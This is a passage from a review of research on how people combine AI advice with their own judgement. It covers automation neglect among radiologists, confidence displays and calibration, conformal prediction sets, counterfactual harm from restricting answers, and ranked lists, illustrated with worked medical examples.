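If the rule is used correctly, *b* and *d* are both 1 and the likelihood ratio allows for any overlap with what the radiologist has already seen. The best-fitting version had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88. These are weights on evidence, unlike the weight of advice in the previous section, which measures how far an answer moves. At *b* = 0.26, a prediction that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only 1.8. Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports the same underweighting in a new experiment with AI recommendations.

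In the best-fitting version, radiologists also treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both come from the same X-ray. This can make them adjust their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a finding is present in 15% of patients and the AI gives 30%. Taken alone, that is evidence for the finding, because it is twice the usual rate. But suppose the radiologist has already seen a shadow and thinks the chance is 50%. If the AI usually gives more than 30% when such a shadow is a real finding, then 30% is evidence against it. The radiologist should lower their estimate, but one who ignores the overlap will raise it. In the data, too, radiologists on average raised their probabilities when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, whereas ideal use of the information would have lowered them.

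Agarwal and colleagues grouped the readings by how ignoring the overlap would change a radiologist's estimate, and measured the AI's actual effect in each group.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in distance from the panel with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, and no further than it should | 25.1% | 9.5 points closer |
| Moves the right way, but possibly too far | 52.4% | 3.2 points further away |
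| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | 4.2 points further away |

The three effects, weighted by their shares, almost cancel out, so their average is nearly zero. The fitted model predicts the direction of each effect but greatly underestimates the size of all three, so it is at best a partial explanation.

The evidence for underweighting is weaker than the evidence for ignoring the overlap. The weights of 0.26 and 0.88 take radiologists' stated probabilities at face value. When the researchers first converted the radiologists' own estimates into how often the findings were actually present, in an appendix, the weights were 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist. Both are still too low, but they are nearly equal, so most of the radiologists' apparent preference for their own judgement disappears. The version in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fitted best.

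Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, because of these errors, it would be best to give most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They leave open whether this would apply to generative AI.

### The user's own confidence

The odds rule also assumes that people know how reliable their own judgement is. When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, a natural shortcut is to go with whichever is more confident, which works only if both levels of confidence are accurate. Suppose that in 100 disagreements the AI is right 70 times and reports 70% confidence each time, while the person is right 30 times but feels 90% sure each time. If the person follows the more confident source, they will always choose their own answer and get 30 right instead of 70.

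People do seem to use something like this shortcut. For *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 135 online participants each sort 192 blurry images into 16 categories such as "bear" and "oven". Participants in this two-stage experiment also rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and the surer they were of their first answer, the less often they switched. The paper also cites an earlier experiment by the same group, in which whether people adopted the AI's advice depended on the difference between its confidence and their own. They were most likely to adopt it when the AI was confident and they were not.

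Participants worked with one of three versions of an older image classifier. One version was worse than people, one was about as good, and one was better. About half the participants saw the classifier's confidence in each category, and the rest saw only its top answer. With the best version, seeing the confidence scores lowered the odds of switching answers by 30% and raised the odds of a right final answer by 14%. The reduction in switching occurred when participants were confident themselves. With the worst version, seeing the scores raised the odds of switching by 56% and lowered the odds of a right final answer by 23%, possibly because that version's scores were misleading.

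If people compare the AI's confidence with their own, those who overrate themselves should reject too much good advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports a study of 249 people who answered multiple-choice logic questions with help from an AI. Participants who overestimated how well they had done relied on the AI significantly less than others did. People who overrate themselves also tend to score badly, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate overconfidence from lack of skill.

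Martin's reanalysis of the radiologists tries to separate the two. It compares radiologists of similar accuracy and measures the gap between each one's average confidence and average accuracy when working without the AI. Those with smaller gaps gained more from the AI. Radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 0.49 percentage points in accuracy, about as much as the average gain. The result is a correlation, and it isn't robust. It falls just short of significance when every radiologist is weighted equally, and further short when the measure is overconfidence alone rather than a gap in either direction.

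Correcting people's estimates of their own performance has had mixed effects on how they rely on AI. He and colleagues gave some participants a tutorial that showed them the right answers and explained why their own choices were wrong. The tutorial made their self-estimates more accurate. Those who had overrated themselves then relied on the AI somewhat more appropriately, although the paper describes the improvement as limited and not statistically significant. Those who had underrated themselves did significantly worse. He and colleagues suggest that these participants came to feel superior to the AI after learning they were better than they had thought.

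With language models, people can also overrate what they and the AI achieve together. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, on logic problems like those in law school admission tests. In the first, people using a language model scored about 3 points better than a comparison standard but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. In most earlier research the weakest performers overestimated themselves the most, but with the model this pattern flattened or disappeared. This kind of overconfidence gives people little reason to reject the AI's advice, but it may stop them from looking for its mistakes.

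### When discounting the AI is reasonable

One defence of people who give an AI little weight is that they know things it doesn't, and the radiology experiment partly supports this. Radiologists were more accurate when they had the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy patch on an X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough points to pneumonia, while its absence makes cancer more likely. Radiologists' unaided estimates also contained information missing from the AI's predictions. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of radiologists, and an ideal combination of the two would have been more accurate than 86%.

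But private knowledge is a reason to add evidence to the AI's estimate, not to give that estimate less weight. In the example of the changing mole, the doctor gives the AI's 30% full weight and then multiplies the odds by 3. The experiment also gives little sign that private knowledge caused the discounting. If it had, radiologists with the clinical history should have stayed further from the AI's predictions than those with only the X-ray, but both groups were about equally far from the predictions.

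A better defence is that users may not know how good the AI is. If a doctor doesn't know whether a tool's "30%" is accurate, it is sensible to treat it as weaker evidence. Agarwal and colleagues don't claim to know whether their radiologists combined the evidence badly or combined it well but with mistaken beliefs about the AI. Practice in combining evidence would address the first problem, and better information about the tool would address the second. The radiologists had seen figures on the AI's accuracy and 50 example predictions, and only 16% of those who answered a closing survey thought it inaccurate.

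The AI may also have deserved less weight than the main analysis assumes. When the researchers measured accuracy against the average view of the other participants who had seen the clinical history, instead of the panel's verdict, the AI was more accurate than only 43% of radiologists. A typical radiologist would then have had less reason to defer to it.

Evidence from hospitals suggests that radiologists have better grounds for adding a diagnosis that an AI didn't make than for rejecting one that it did. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied an AI in routine clinical use that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Follow-up scans were more likely to support radiologists when they diagnosed a clot that the AI had not detected than when they dismissed one that it had flagged. This comparison may be biased, however, because doctors don't order follow-up scans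 at random, and whoever reads the second scan may know what the first report concluded.

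## How people read confidence numbers, and whether calibration helps them

A confidence score helps only if people respond to it and their answers improve as a result. In an early experiment, people responded to the scores, but their answers did not improve.

### Following the scores without doing better

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online participants to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants practised on 20 cases and then judged 40 more, first alone and then with help from a machine-learning model. The researchers chose cases that spread the model's confidence evenly between 50% and 100%. On these cases the model was right 75% of the time and the participants 65%. Half the participants also saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of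 10 it is right about similar people.

Participants who weren't shown the model's confidence scores switched to its answer about equally often, however confident it was. Those who saw the scores switched more often when the model's confidence was above 80%. This happened even among participants who had to decide whether to hand a case to the model without seeing its prediction. Judging by their behaviour, participants who saw scores had better calibrated trust, but their final answers were no more accurate than those of participants who didn't.

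These findings are compatible because a confidence score shows how likely the AI is to be right, not whether the person would do better. Zhang and colleagues found that people also struggled with the cases on which the model was unsure, and were less accurate than the model at every level of model confidence. When the model was confident, people had usually already reached the same answer. A hypothetical example with 200 skin lesions shows how little there may be to gain.

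| AI's confidence | Lesions | AI right | Doctor right at first | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 95 | 85 | 18 |
| Low | 100 | 56 | 50 | 46 |

A doctor who ignores the AI's confidence scores and switches to its answer in a random half of the cases where they disagree can expect 143 right answers. A doctor who switches whenever the AI is confident, and only then, can expect 145, and one who always follows the AI can expect 151.

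Confidence scores should help more when people know things the AI doesn't. Zhang and colleagues tried to create this situation by giving some participants a model that didn't use marital status, the most informative attribute, and telling them so. This made no clear difference, but the model was almost as accurate as the full one, so the extra knowledge gave people little advantage. With only nine people in each of eight conditions, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues found a modest improvement in their study of blurry images, when the classifier was better than people.

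### Whether better-calibrated numbers change behaviour

The model in the census experiment was already well calibrated, but many neural networks are overconfident. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether correcting their scores changes what people do. In one task, 150 participants imagined planning an outdoor activity. They saw a neural network's probability of rain for each of 20 days and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel. In another, 175 participants acted as loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve each of 20 loans, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. After learning what had happened in each case, participants rated their trust in the model from 1 to 7.

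Calibration reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain, and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. But the correlation between the model's scores and participants' ratings hardly changed, rising slightly for rain and falling slightly for loans. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly either.

Nizri and colleagues also tested scores that they had adjusted for how people perceive probabilities. Prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Its standard formula is

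perceived probability = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, a value the researchers took from an international survey, people would treat 10% as about 17% and 90% as about 79%. The adjustment offsets this by displaying more extreme numbers, such as 90% when the true chance is about 79%. In both tasks, calibrated scores with this adjustment correlated significantly more strongly with participants' ratings than calibrated scores without it. Trust ratings again stayed the same.

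The correlation is a limited test of calibration. Recalibrating scores mostly keeps them in the same order, so people who are more likely to cancel as the number rises will show a similar correlation either way. The correlation also can't show whether people cancelled at a sensible level of risk. The adjusted scores were more spread out, which can raise a correlation by itself, but this probably doesn't fully explain the result, because a control group that saw similar scores followed by random outcomes had a lower correlation.

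### Percentages and frequencies

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) also found little difference between raw and calibrated percentages when people judged skin lesions. Fifty people without medical training judged photographs of 12 moles and three melanomas, first alone and then with an image classifier's answer. Calibration lowered the classifier's average confidence from 88% to 80%, its accuracy on these 15 cases. One group saw no confidence score, while the others saw a raw percentage, a calibrated percentage or a calibrated frequency. For a confidence of 72%, the frequency group read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar samples benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

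When participants disagreed with the AI, only the group shown frequencies switched answers more often when the AI was more confident. In the groups shown percentages, switching had no clear relation to the score. When participants and the AI agreed on a wrong answer, confidence fell by an average of 2.5 points on a 100-point scale in the frequency group, but rose by 13 points in the group without scores.

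However, the frequency group did not resist wrong advice any better. When the AI was wrong and participants had first been right, the frequency group switched to the AI's answer in 12 of 21 cases, compared with eight of 18 in the group without scores. One reason is that the classifier's raw confidence was 94% and 82% on two of its three mistakes. The 94% score was for a melanoma that the classifier called benign, though 86% of participants had first identified it correctly. Following such a score more closely leads to worse decisions, and no format can make up for scores that don't separate right answers from wrong ones well.

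It's also unclear whether the frequency format made the difference. The message contains two numbers, and a reader who compares 51 with 100 may conclude that the AI is right only half the time. Zhang and colleagues also used frequencies successfully, but after every case they told participants whether their own answer and the model's had been right, while Cao and colleagues gave no feedback. Neither experiment tested verbal categories, such as "high confidence", or graphics, such as bars. Categories hide the differences between the scores within them, and the designer has to decide where one category ends and the next begins.

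In the skin-lesion study, participants' first answers predicted their final ones. Those who already agreed with the AI changed their answer in six of 375 cases, while those who disagreed switched in 200 of 375. All of them answered before seeing the AI's output, so the study can't show the effect of asking for an answer first. As in the study of blurry images, participants switched less often when they had been confident. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of initial confidence lowered the odds of adopting conflicting advice by 42%. Cao and colleagues' participants were also less willing to switch from "cancer" to "benign" than the other way round, possibly because missing a cancer is the more serious mistake rather than because they distrusted the AI.

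### Learning to correct a score

A doctor who uses the same system for months might learn that it is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested how well people learn this kind of correction. In each of 50 trials, 200 participants watched coloured dots for a second, then saw a simulated AI's answer about which colour was most numerous and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether their judgement was correct. The colours were equally numerous, so only the AI's confidence score could help them judge.

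The AI was right half the time in every group, but the link between its stated confidence and its accuracy differed from group to group. In the overconfident group, for example, it was usually wrong unless its stated confidence was above about 75%.

| Type of score | When the AI was usually right | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
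| Overconfident | Above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to adjust for overconfident and underconfident AI scores within 50 trials. Reversed scores, where higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, were much harder to adjust for. In that group, 44% of participants were still right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. By the end, they mostly ignored the score instead of treating high confidence as a sign of error.

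To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers fitted a model in which people translate the AI's stated confidence *c* into their own estimate *v* that it is right:

log odds of *v* = *t* + *s* × (log odds of *c*)

Here *t* is baseline trust and *s* is sensitivity to the score. After each trial, the person compares *v* with the result, which counts as 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference is the prediction error:

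- *t* changes by a learning rate × the error
- *s* changes by a separate learning rate × the error × the log odds of *c*

The learning rates also depend on whether the AI was right or wrong. Suppose someone in the overconfident group starts near the average, with *t* = 0.62 and *s* = 0.55, and so reads a stated 90% as about 86%. If the AI turns out to be wrong, the fitted learning rates lower *t* to 0.22 and *s* to 0.46, and the person would read the next 90% as 77%. By trial 50, *t* had fallen to about −1.9 and *s* had risen to about 2.8, so a typical participant who had read a stated 50% as 65% at the start was reading it as 13%.

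These results suggest that poor calibration matters less than poor discrimination if people get feedback. But conditions in the experiment were very favourable. The scores separated right from wrong answers so cleanly that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of them correctly, and the feedback was immediate. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out.

### When calibrated scores mislead

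Calibration can also fail people who interpret the score as intended. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) call a decision-maker rational if higher confidence, whether the AI's or their own, never makes them less inclined to act. They prove that in some situations no such person can make the best decisions, even with a perfectly calibrated score.

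Suppose an AI gives 100 lesions a 20% chance of melanoma and another 100 a 30% chance. In the 20% group, a doctor's suspicion usually comes from something the patient said, which is evidence the AI didn't have. But in the 30% group, it comes from a dark colour that the AI has already taken into account, so the doctor's suspicion adds no information.

| AI's score | Doctor's first impression | Lesions | Melanomas | Actual risk |
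|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Not suspicious | 80 | 10 | 12.5% |
| 20% | Suspicious | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 30% | Not suspicious | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| 30% | Suspicious | 50 | 15 | 30% |

The AI is calibrated, and the doctor's suspicion is informative too, since 25 of the 70 suspicious lesions are melanomas but only 25 of the other 130. If an unnecessary biopsy counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 2, the doctor should take a biopsy only when the risk is above 33%. The ideal rule is therefore to take a biopsy of suspicious lesions scored at 20% but not of suspicious lesions scored at 30%, which looks absurd. The best rule that satisfies the definition of rationality leads to 95 units of harm in total, compared with 90 for the ideal rule.

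"Rational" has a narrow meaning here, since someone who had seen enough outcomes could learn the exception, and a perfect reasoner would act on it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue only that people are unlikely to discover it. Li and Steyvers's experiment supports this claim, because many participants failed to learn a simpler reversal of the scores even with constant feedback.

The proposed solution is *alignment* between the AI's confidence and the user's. Alignment requires that if both are at least as high in one group of cases as in another, the outcome is at least as likely in the first group. One way to achieve this is to calibrate the AI's scores separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the doctor would first record whether they were suspicious, and the system would then show 50% for the lesions in the second row. The doctor could then compare that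 number with the 33% threshold. But the system would need enough past cases at each level of the user's confidence to calibrate the scores.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested their theory on 15,063 existing predictions by 471 people across four tasks. Alignment was nearly perfect in only one task, recognising American cities in photographs, which was also the only task where people with the AI's help did better than the AI alone. Because the tasks also differed in other ways, the researchers advised caution and called for an experiment that varied alignment within a single task.

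Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, ran an experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's calibrated probability of red and could change their guess. In one group, the researchers made alignment worse by choosing cards that leaned towards the AI's estimate. When the first guess was not the better one, participants in the better-aligned groups switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often.

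That is a large effect, but the theory may not explain it. A rational participant could have reached almost the same accuracy in every group. A simpler explanation is that the AI's estimate contradicted bad first guesses less often in the poorly aligned group, because the cards that had misled participants leaned towards that estimate. When the researchers kept those cards and realigned the AI's scores instead, the share of best guesses rose by only two percentage points.

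### Overstating confidence on purpose

A score calibrated for each level of the user's confidence is still accurate, whereas *Uncalibrated models can improve human-AI collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested the effect of showing people inaccurate scores. According to Nizri and colleagues' summary, people made more accurate final decisions, and felt surer of them, when the AI's confidence was overstated.

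Showing a score more extreme than the true one can help if people give the AI's evidence too little weight, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study seemed to. Suppose someone with no view of their own starts at 50%, and the AI's evidence moves their odds by only the square root of what it should. If the system shows the true score of 75%, which means odds of 3, they reach odds of only 1.7, or 63%. If it shows 90%, which means odds of 9, they reach odds of 3, or the correct 75%.

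Another user may take the 90% literally and think the AI is wrong one time in 10 when it is wrong one time in four. The inflated number is also useless for other purposes, such as comparing a risk with a threshold or explaining it to a patient. Designers can defend the number as a way to give users accurate beliefs only if they know how each user reads numbers, and even then the system is open to the objection that it manipulates people who haven't agreed to it. Nizri and colleagues' adjusted scores face the same objection, since they also display a number that the designers know to be wrong.

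The benefit may not last either. In Li and Steyvers's overconfident group, participants accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials but only 19% in the last ten. Li and Steyvers did not test scores deliberately inflated to help users, but people who get feedback would probably learn to discount those too. Without feedback, the effect might last longer, but it would be hard to check whether the inflated scores were still helping.

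## Sets of possible answers

A system can show a *prediction set* instead of a single answer with a number attached. This is an unordered set of plausible answers, built to contain the true one at a chosen rate. A larger set indicates more uncertainty. For a clear photograph of a skin lesion, the set might contain only "ordinary mole", while for a blurred one it might also contain melanoma and seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth). A top-3 list always has three entries, so its length doesn't indicate how uncertain the system is.

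### How conformal prediction builds a set

The usual method is *conformal prediction*, which Vovk and colleagues set out in 2005. It works with any trained classifier, but it needs some held-out cases, meaning cases with known answers that played no part in the training. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the common version:

1. Score each held-out case by how badly the true answer fits. The simplest score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true answer. If a lesion was a melanoma and the classifier gave melanoma 30%, the score is 0.7.
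2. Sort the *n* scores from smallest to largest. The cut-off is the score at position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *a*)⌉, where *a* is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new case, score every possible answer in the same way and include each one whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 held-out lesions and an error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 15%.

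| Mole | Melanoma | Seborrhoeic keratosis | Other | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3% | 1% | 1% | Mole |
| 55% | 40% | 3% | 2% | Mole, melanoma |
| 42% | 26% | 20% | 12% | Mole, melanoma, seborrhoeic keratosis |

The method works because, if a new lesion comes from the same source as the 99 held-out ones, the score of its true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with their scores. There is a 90% chance that it falls in the lowest 90 places, and in that case the set includes the true diagnosis. This holds even if the classifier's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor classifier will produce larger sets.

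### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over cases like the held-out ones and does not apply to each case. Suppose a clinic sees 900 ordinary lesions and 100 unusual ones. If the sets contain the true diagnosis for 864 of the ordinary lesions and 36 of the unusual ones, the overall rate is 90%, but the sets for unusual lesions miss the true diagnosis almost two times in three. Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied papers wrongly describe these sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. No method can guarantee the rate for each case without assumptions about how the data are distributed. Some versions aim for that rate within chosen groups of patients, but they need more data.

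The average also runs over all the held-out samples the clinic might have drawn, so a clinic that sets its cut-off once, using 99 lesions, could easily end up with a true rate of 87% or 93%. The guarantee no longer holds if new cases differ from the held-out ones, for example because the clinic has bought a different camera.

### How people use a set

A set of possible answers includes no method for choosing among them, and Hullman and colleagues describe several strategies. Some people form their own view and use the set to check it, while others use the set to narrow down the options before looking closely. Participants reported both of these strategies in an experiment by Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. Of those who saw sets, about 39% said they looked at the AI's suggestions first and then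 judged them, and about 23% said they started from their own impression. A person may also treat every answer in the set as equally likely and every answer outside it as impossible.

These strategies can lead to different decisions. Suppose a doctor first thinks a lesion has a 50% chance of being a mole, 33% of being seborrhoeic keratosis and 17% of being melanoma. A set built at the 90% rate then contains only the last two. A doctor who uses the set to check that impression might split 90% between them in proportion to their earlier chances, which gives melanoma 30%. A doctor who treats the members as equally likely gives it 50%. If missing a melanoma is twice as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the threshold for a biopsy is a 33% chance of melanoma, so the first doctor waits and the second takes a biopsy. Both are guessing, because the set doesn't show how likely each member is. The first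 doctor is also applying an average rate of 90% to a single lesion.

The best set size depends on who uses the set. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme users, an expert who always recognises the true answer if the set contains it, and a guesser who picks a member at random. If sets of two contain the true answer 80% of the time, the expert's accuracy is 80% and the guesser's is 40%. If sets of five contain it 95% of the time, the expert's accuracy rises to 95% but the guesser's falls to 19%.

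Very cautious users can choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad, a rule Hullman and colleagues take from work by Kiyani and colleagues. If the set is "mole, melanoma", the worst result of a biopsy is an unnecessary procedure and the worst result of waiting is a missed melanoma, so the doctor does the biopsy. The rule leads to a biopsy whenever melanoma is in the set, however unlikely, which many doctors and patients would not want. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) studies when acting on a set is justified for choices such as treatments, where the outcome depends on the action.

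### What a set leaves out

A rational user with no other information can do at least as well with a full list of calibrated probabilities as with a set. In the example above, one lesion might have an 80% chance of being a mole and an 18% chance of being a melanoma, and another might have the reverse. Both produce the set "mole, melanoma". A third lesion with a 12% chance of melanoma gets the set "mole", because 12% is below the cut-off. The set leaves out melanoma even though a doctor who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should take a biopsy at any risk above 10%.

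This comparison assumes that calibrated probabilities are available. Hullman and colleagues note that the data needed to calibrate a full list grows exponentially with the number of possible answers, whereas a set can reach its average rate even when the underlying probabilities are poor. People also have limited attention, so a set that reduces 1,000 options to five may be more useful to them than 1,000 accurate probabilities.

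### Sets of varying size against lists of three

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether varying the size of a set helps. The researchers recruited 450 people online for three tasks: recognising objects that appeared for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in Reddit comments, and classifying names in Wikipedia sentences. Each task had 10 or 20 possible answers. For each task, 50 people worked without AI, 50 saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched how often the sets and the lists contained the right answer and told participants that rate, but did not show how the model ranked the answers or how confident it was. Participants could choose any answer, and learned the correct one after each trial.

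People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with top-3 lists in all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with sets and 55.4% with lists. Sets had no consistent effect on speed. The sets averaged 1.7 to 2.5 answers and helped most when they contained only one. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with sets averaging 2.8 answers instead of 2.5, accuracy was 56.9%. People did about as well as before on sets of any given size, but fewer sets contained only one answer.

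This is good evidence that people can use the size of a set, but the top-3 list was a weak comparison. The list had no order or scores, so people couldn't tell which answer the model rated most likely, as they could when a set had only one member. The experiment therefore can't show that a set is better than a single answer with a confidence score. In the emotion and name tasks, the model's top answer alone was also more accurate than people with sets, and in the emotion task it was right 67.2% of the time.

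### Sets with a thousand possible answers

Zhang and colleagues used a much harder task, in which 600 people each labelled 16 photographs from a collection with 1,000 categories. Participants saw no prediction, the model's top answer, its top ten answers or a conformal set built to contain the correct label 95% of the time. The top-1 and top-10 displays included the model's confidence scores. The sets showed no scores but were sorted by confidence, so a label's position may also have affected people's choices. Participants could search for any of the 1,000 labels. Four of each person's photographs were like those the model had learned from, and the researchers had corrupted the other 12 with effects such as blur, snow or frost. They also grouped the photographs by how hard they were for the model and by set size.

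Zhang and colleagues conclude that sets reduced accuracy on familiar photographs and improved it on hard, corrupted ones compared with the other displays, but their detailed results are less consistent.

| Photographs | Average set size | Right answer shown: top-1, top-10, set | Accuracy with top-1 | With top-10 | With set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, hard, smaller sets | 8 | 40%, 100%, 90% | 56% | 65% | 74% |
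| Corrupted, easy | 17 | 100%, 100%, 100% | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Corrupted, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 0%, 60%, 90% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Corrupted, hard, larger sets | 91 | 10%, 20%, 90% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

Sets had the highest accuracy in the first row, even though the photographs were familiar, but their margin over the top-10 list is uncertain. They had the lowest accuracy of the three displays on easy corrupted photographs, where every display always contained the right answer and the extra options only added wrong ones. On hard corrupted photographs, sets did better than the shorter displays because those often lacked the right answer. But people without any AI scored 52% on the photographs in the last row, so a set of about 91 labels was no better than no AI help.

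The conformal guarantee doesn't apply to corrupted photographs, so it doesn't explain the success on them. The sets happened to grow large enough to include the right answer for 90% of the hard photographs chosen for the experiment. In other samples of corrupted photographs, Zhang and colleagues found that the sets included the right answer about 80% of the time, well below the intended 95%. Each row is also based on only 10 or 20 photographs.

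The two experiments differ mainly in what they compared. Cresswell and colleagues gave people sets that were shorter on average than the lists and equally likely to contain the right answer, so the sets had a built-in advantage. Zhang and colleagues used sets that often had more than ten entries, and compared them with displays that included confidence scores, which the sets lacked. Length can't fully explain why these sets did worse, because they also did worse on easy corrupted photographs when they averaged only five labels. The lack of scores may have contributed there. Together, the results support using sets when they are short, or when a fixed list would leave out the right answer.

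*Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) proposes shortening sets by replacing many similar labels with a broader category, such as "dog" for a dozen breeds. The only human evaluators were the researchers themselves, who preferred the broader categories in 52% of judgements on one dataset and 58% on another. They found very general labels such as "object" unhelpful, and did not test whether the broader categories helped people make better decisions.

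### Forbidding answers outside the set

Participants in both experiments could reject the whole set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested a system that removes this option. In the study, 2,751 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, giving 194,407 answers in total. People using the strict version had to choose from the set, while those using the lenient version could also select "Other" and then pick any category. An older image classifier produced the sets. It was right 84.8% of the time, compared with 76.0% for people working alone.

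The strict version gave higher accuracy at every error rate that produced competitive results. People who are free to answer outside the set don't know when it is wrong, so they sometimes reject a set that contains the right answer. Suppose that sets for 1,000 lesions contain the true diagnosis 950 times. Doctors who are free to answer outside the set do so in 60 of those 950 cases, and would have got 45 of the 60 right if they had been made to choose from it. In the other 50 cases, free doctors find the true diagnosis 20 times and restricted doctors never do. Overall, the restriction leads to 25 more correct diagnoses.

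If the photographs came from an unfamiliar camera, the sets might leave out 150 correct diagnoses, 60 of which doctors might have found if they could choose freely. The restriction would then probably do more harm than good. It is also riskier when doctors have information that the classifier lacks, such as the patient's history, because they are then more likely to be right when the set is wrong. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested members of the public on a single task, using the same photographs the classifier was given, so their result may not carry over to experts.

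Even when limiting people to a set of possible answers raises average accuracy, it makes some people wrong who would have been right alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this *counterfactual harm*. They assume that anyone who finds the right answer among many options would also find it in a smaller set that contains it. Harm then occurs only when a person's unaided answer is right and the set excludes it. A designer can therefore use answers people gave without help to estimate the harm before anyone uses the system.

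The researchers use this to cap harm. The designer counts the held-out cases in which the set would have excluded a person's right answer, adds 1, and divides by *n* + 1, where *n* is the number of held-out cases. The result must not exceed the cap. With 99 cases and a cap of 5%, the sets may exclude at most four right answers. If they exclude more, the designer loosens the cut-off, which makes the sets larger.

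Straitouri and colleagues tested this on the same kind of distorted photographs and found that every system caused some harm unless it offered all 16 categories. The most accurate systems exceeded a 1% ceiling on harm, so a designer who wanted to stay under it had to give up some accuracy. Nobody can verify the assumption behind the estimate, because that would require observing the same person answering the same case both with and without the restriction. A weaker assumption that experiments can check gives only a range for the harm, often a wide one.

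*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) proposes combining the choices of several experts, typically by majority vote, but no vote can recover the right answer if it is missing from the set they all have to choose from. Even when average harm is capped, it can also be concentrated in a few diagnoses or groups of patients. In simulations in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, adjusting how the sets were built raised accuracy on the answers users most often got wrong and only slightly lowered it on those they most often got right.

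## Ranked lists and the effect of position

Search engines, hiring sites and diagnostic tools often rank their answers from highest score to lowest. The order gives people information that an unordered set lacks, but it also affects which answers they read and how they judge them. For example, a doctor may choose a diagnosis when it is listed first but overlook it when it is listed third.

### What a rank leaves out

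A rank shows which of two answers scored higher, but not by how much. For *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) collected three lists of workers from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, along with the relevance scores used to rank them. On one list, the top two workers scored 0.7771 and 0.7764, and the third scored 0.7241. A numbered list shows each gap as one step, although the gap between second and third was about 75 times the gap between first and second.

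A rank also doesn't show whether any answer is good enough, because something comes first even when every option is poor. The top worker on one TaskRabbit list scored 0.7996, while the tenth and last worker on another scored 0.8339. If the scores mean the same thing in both searches, the tenth worker was the better match.

### Two models of how people choose from a list

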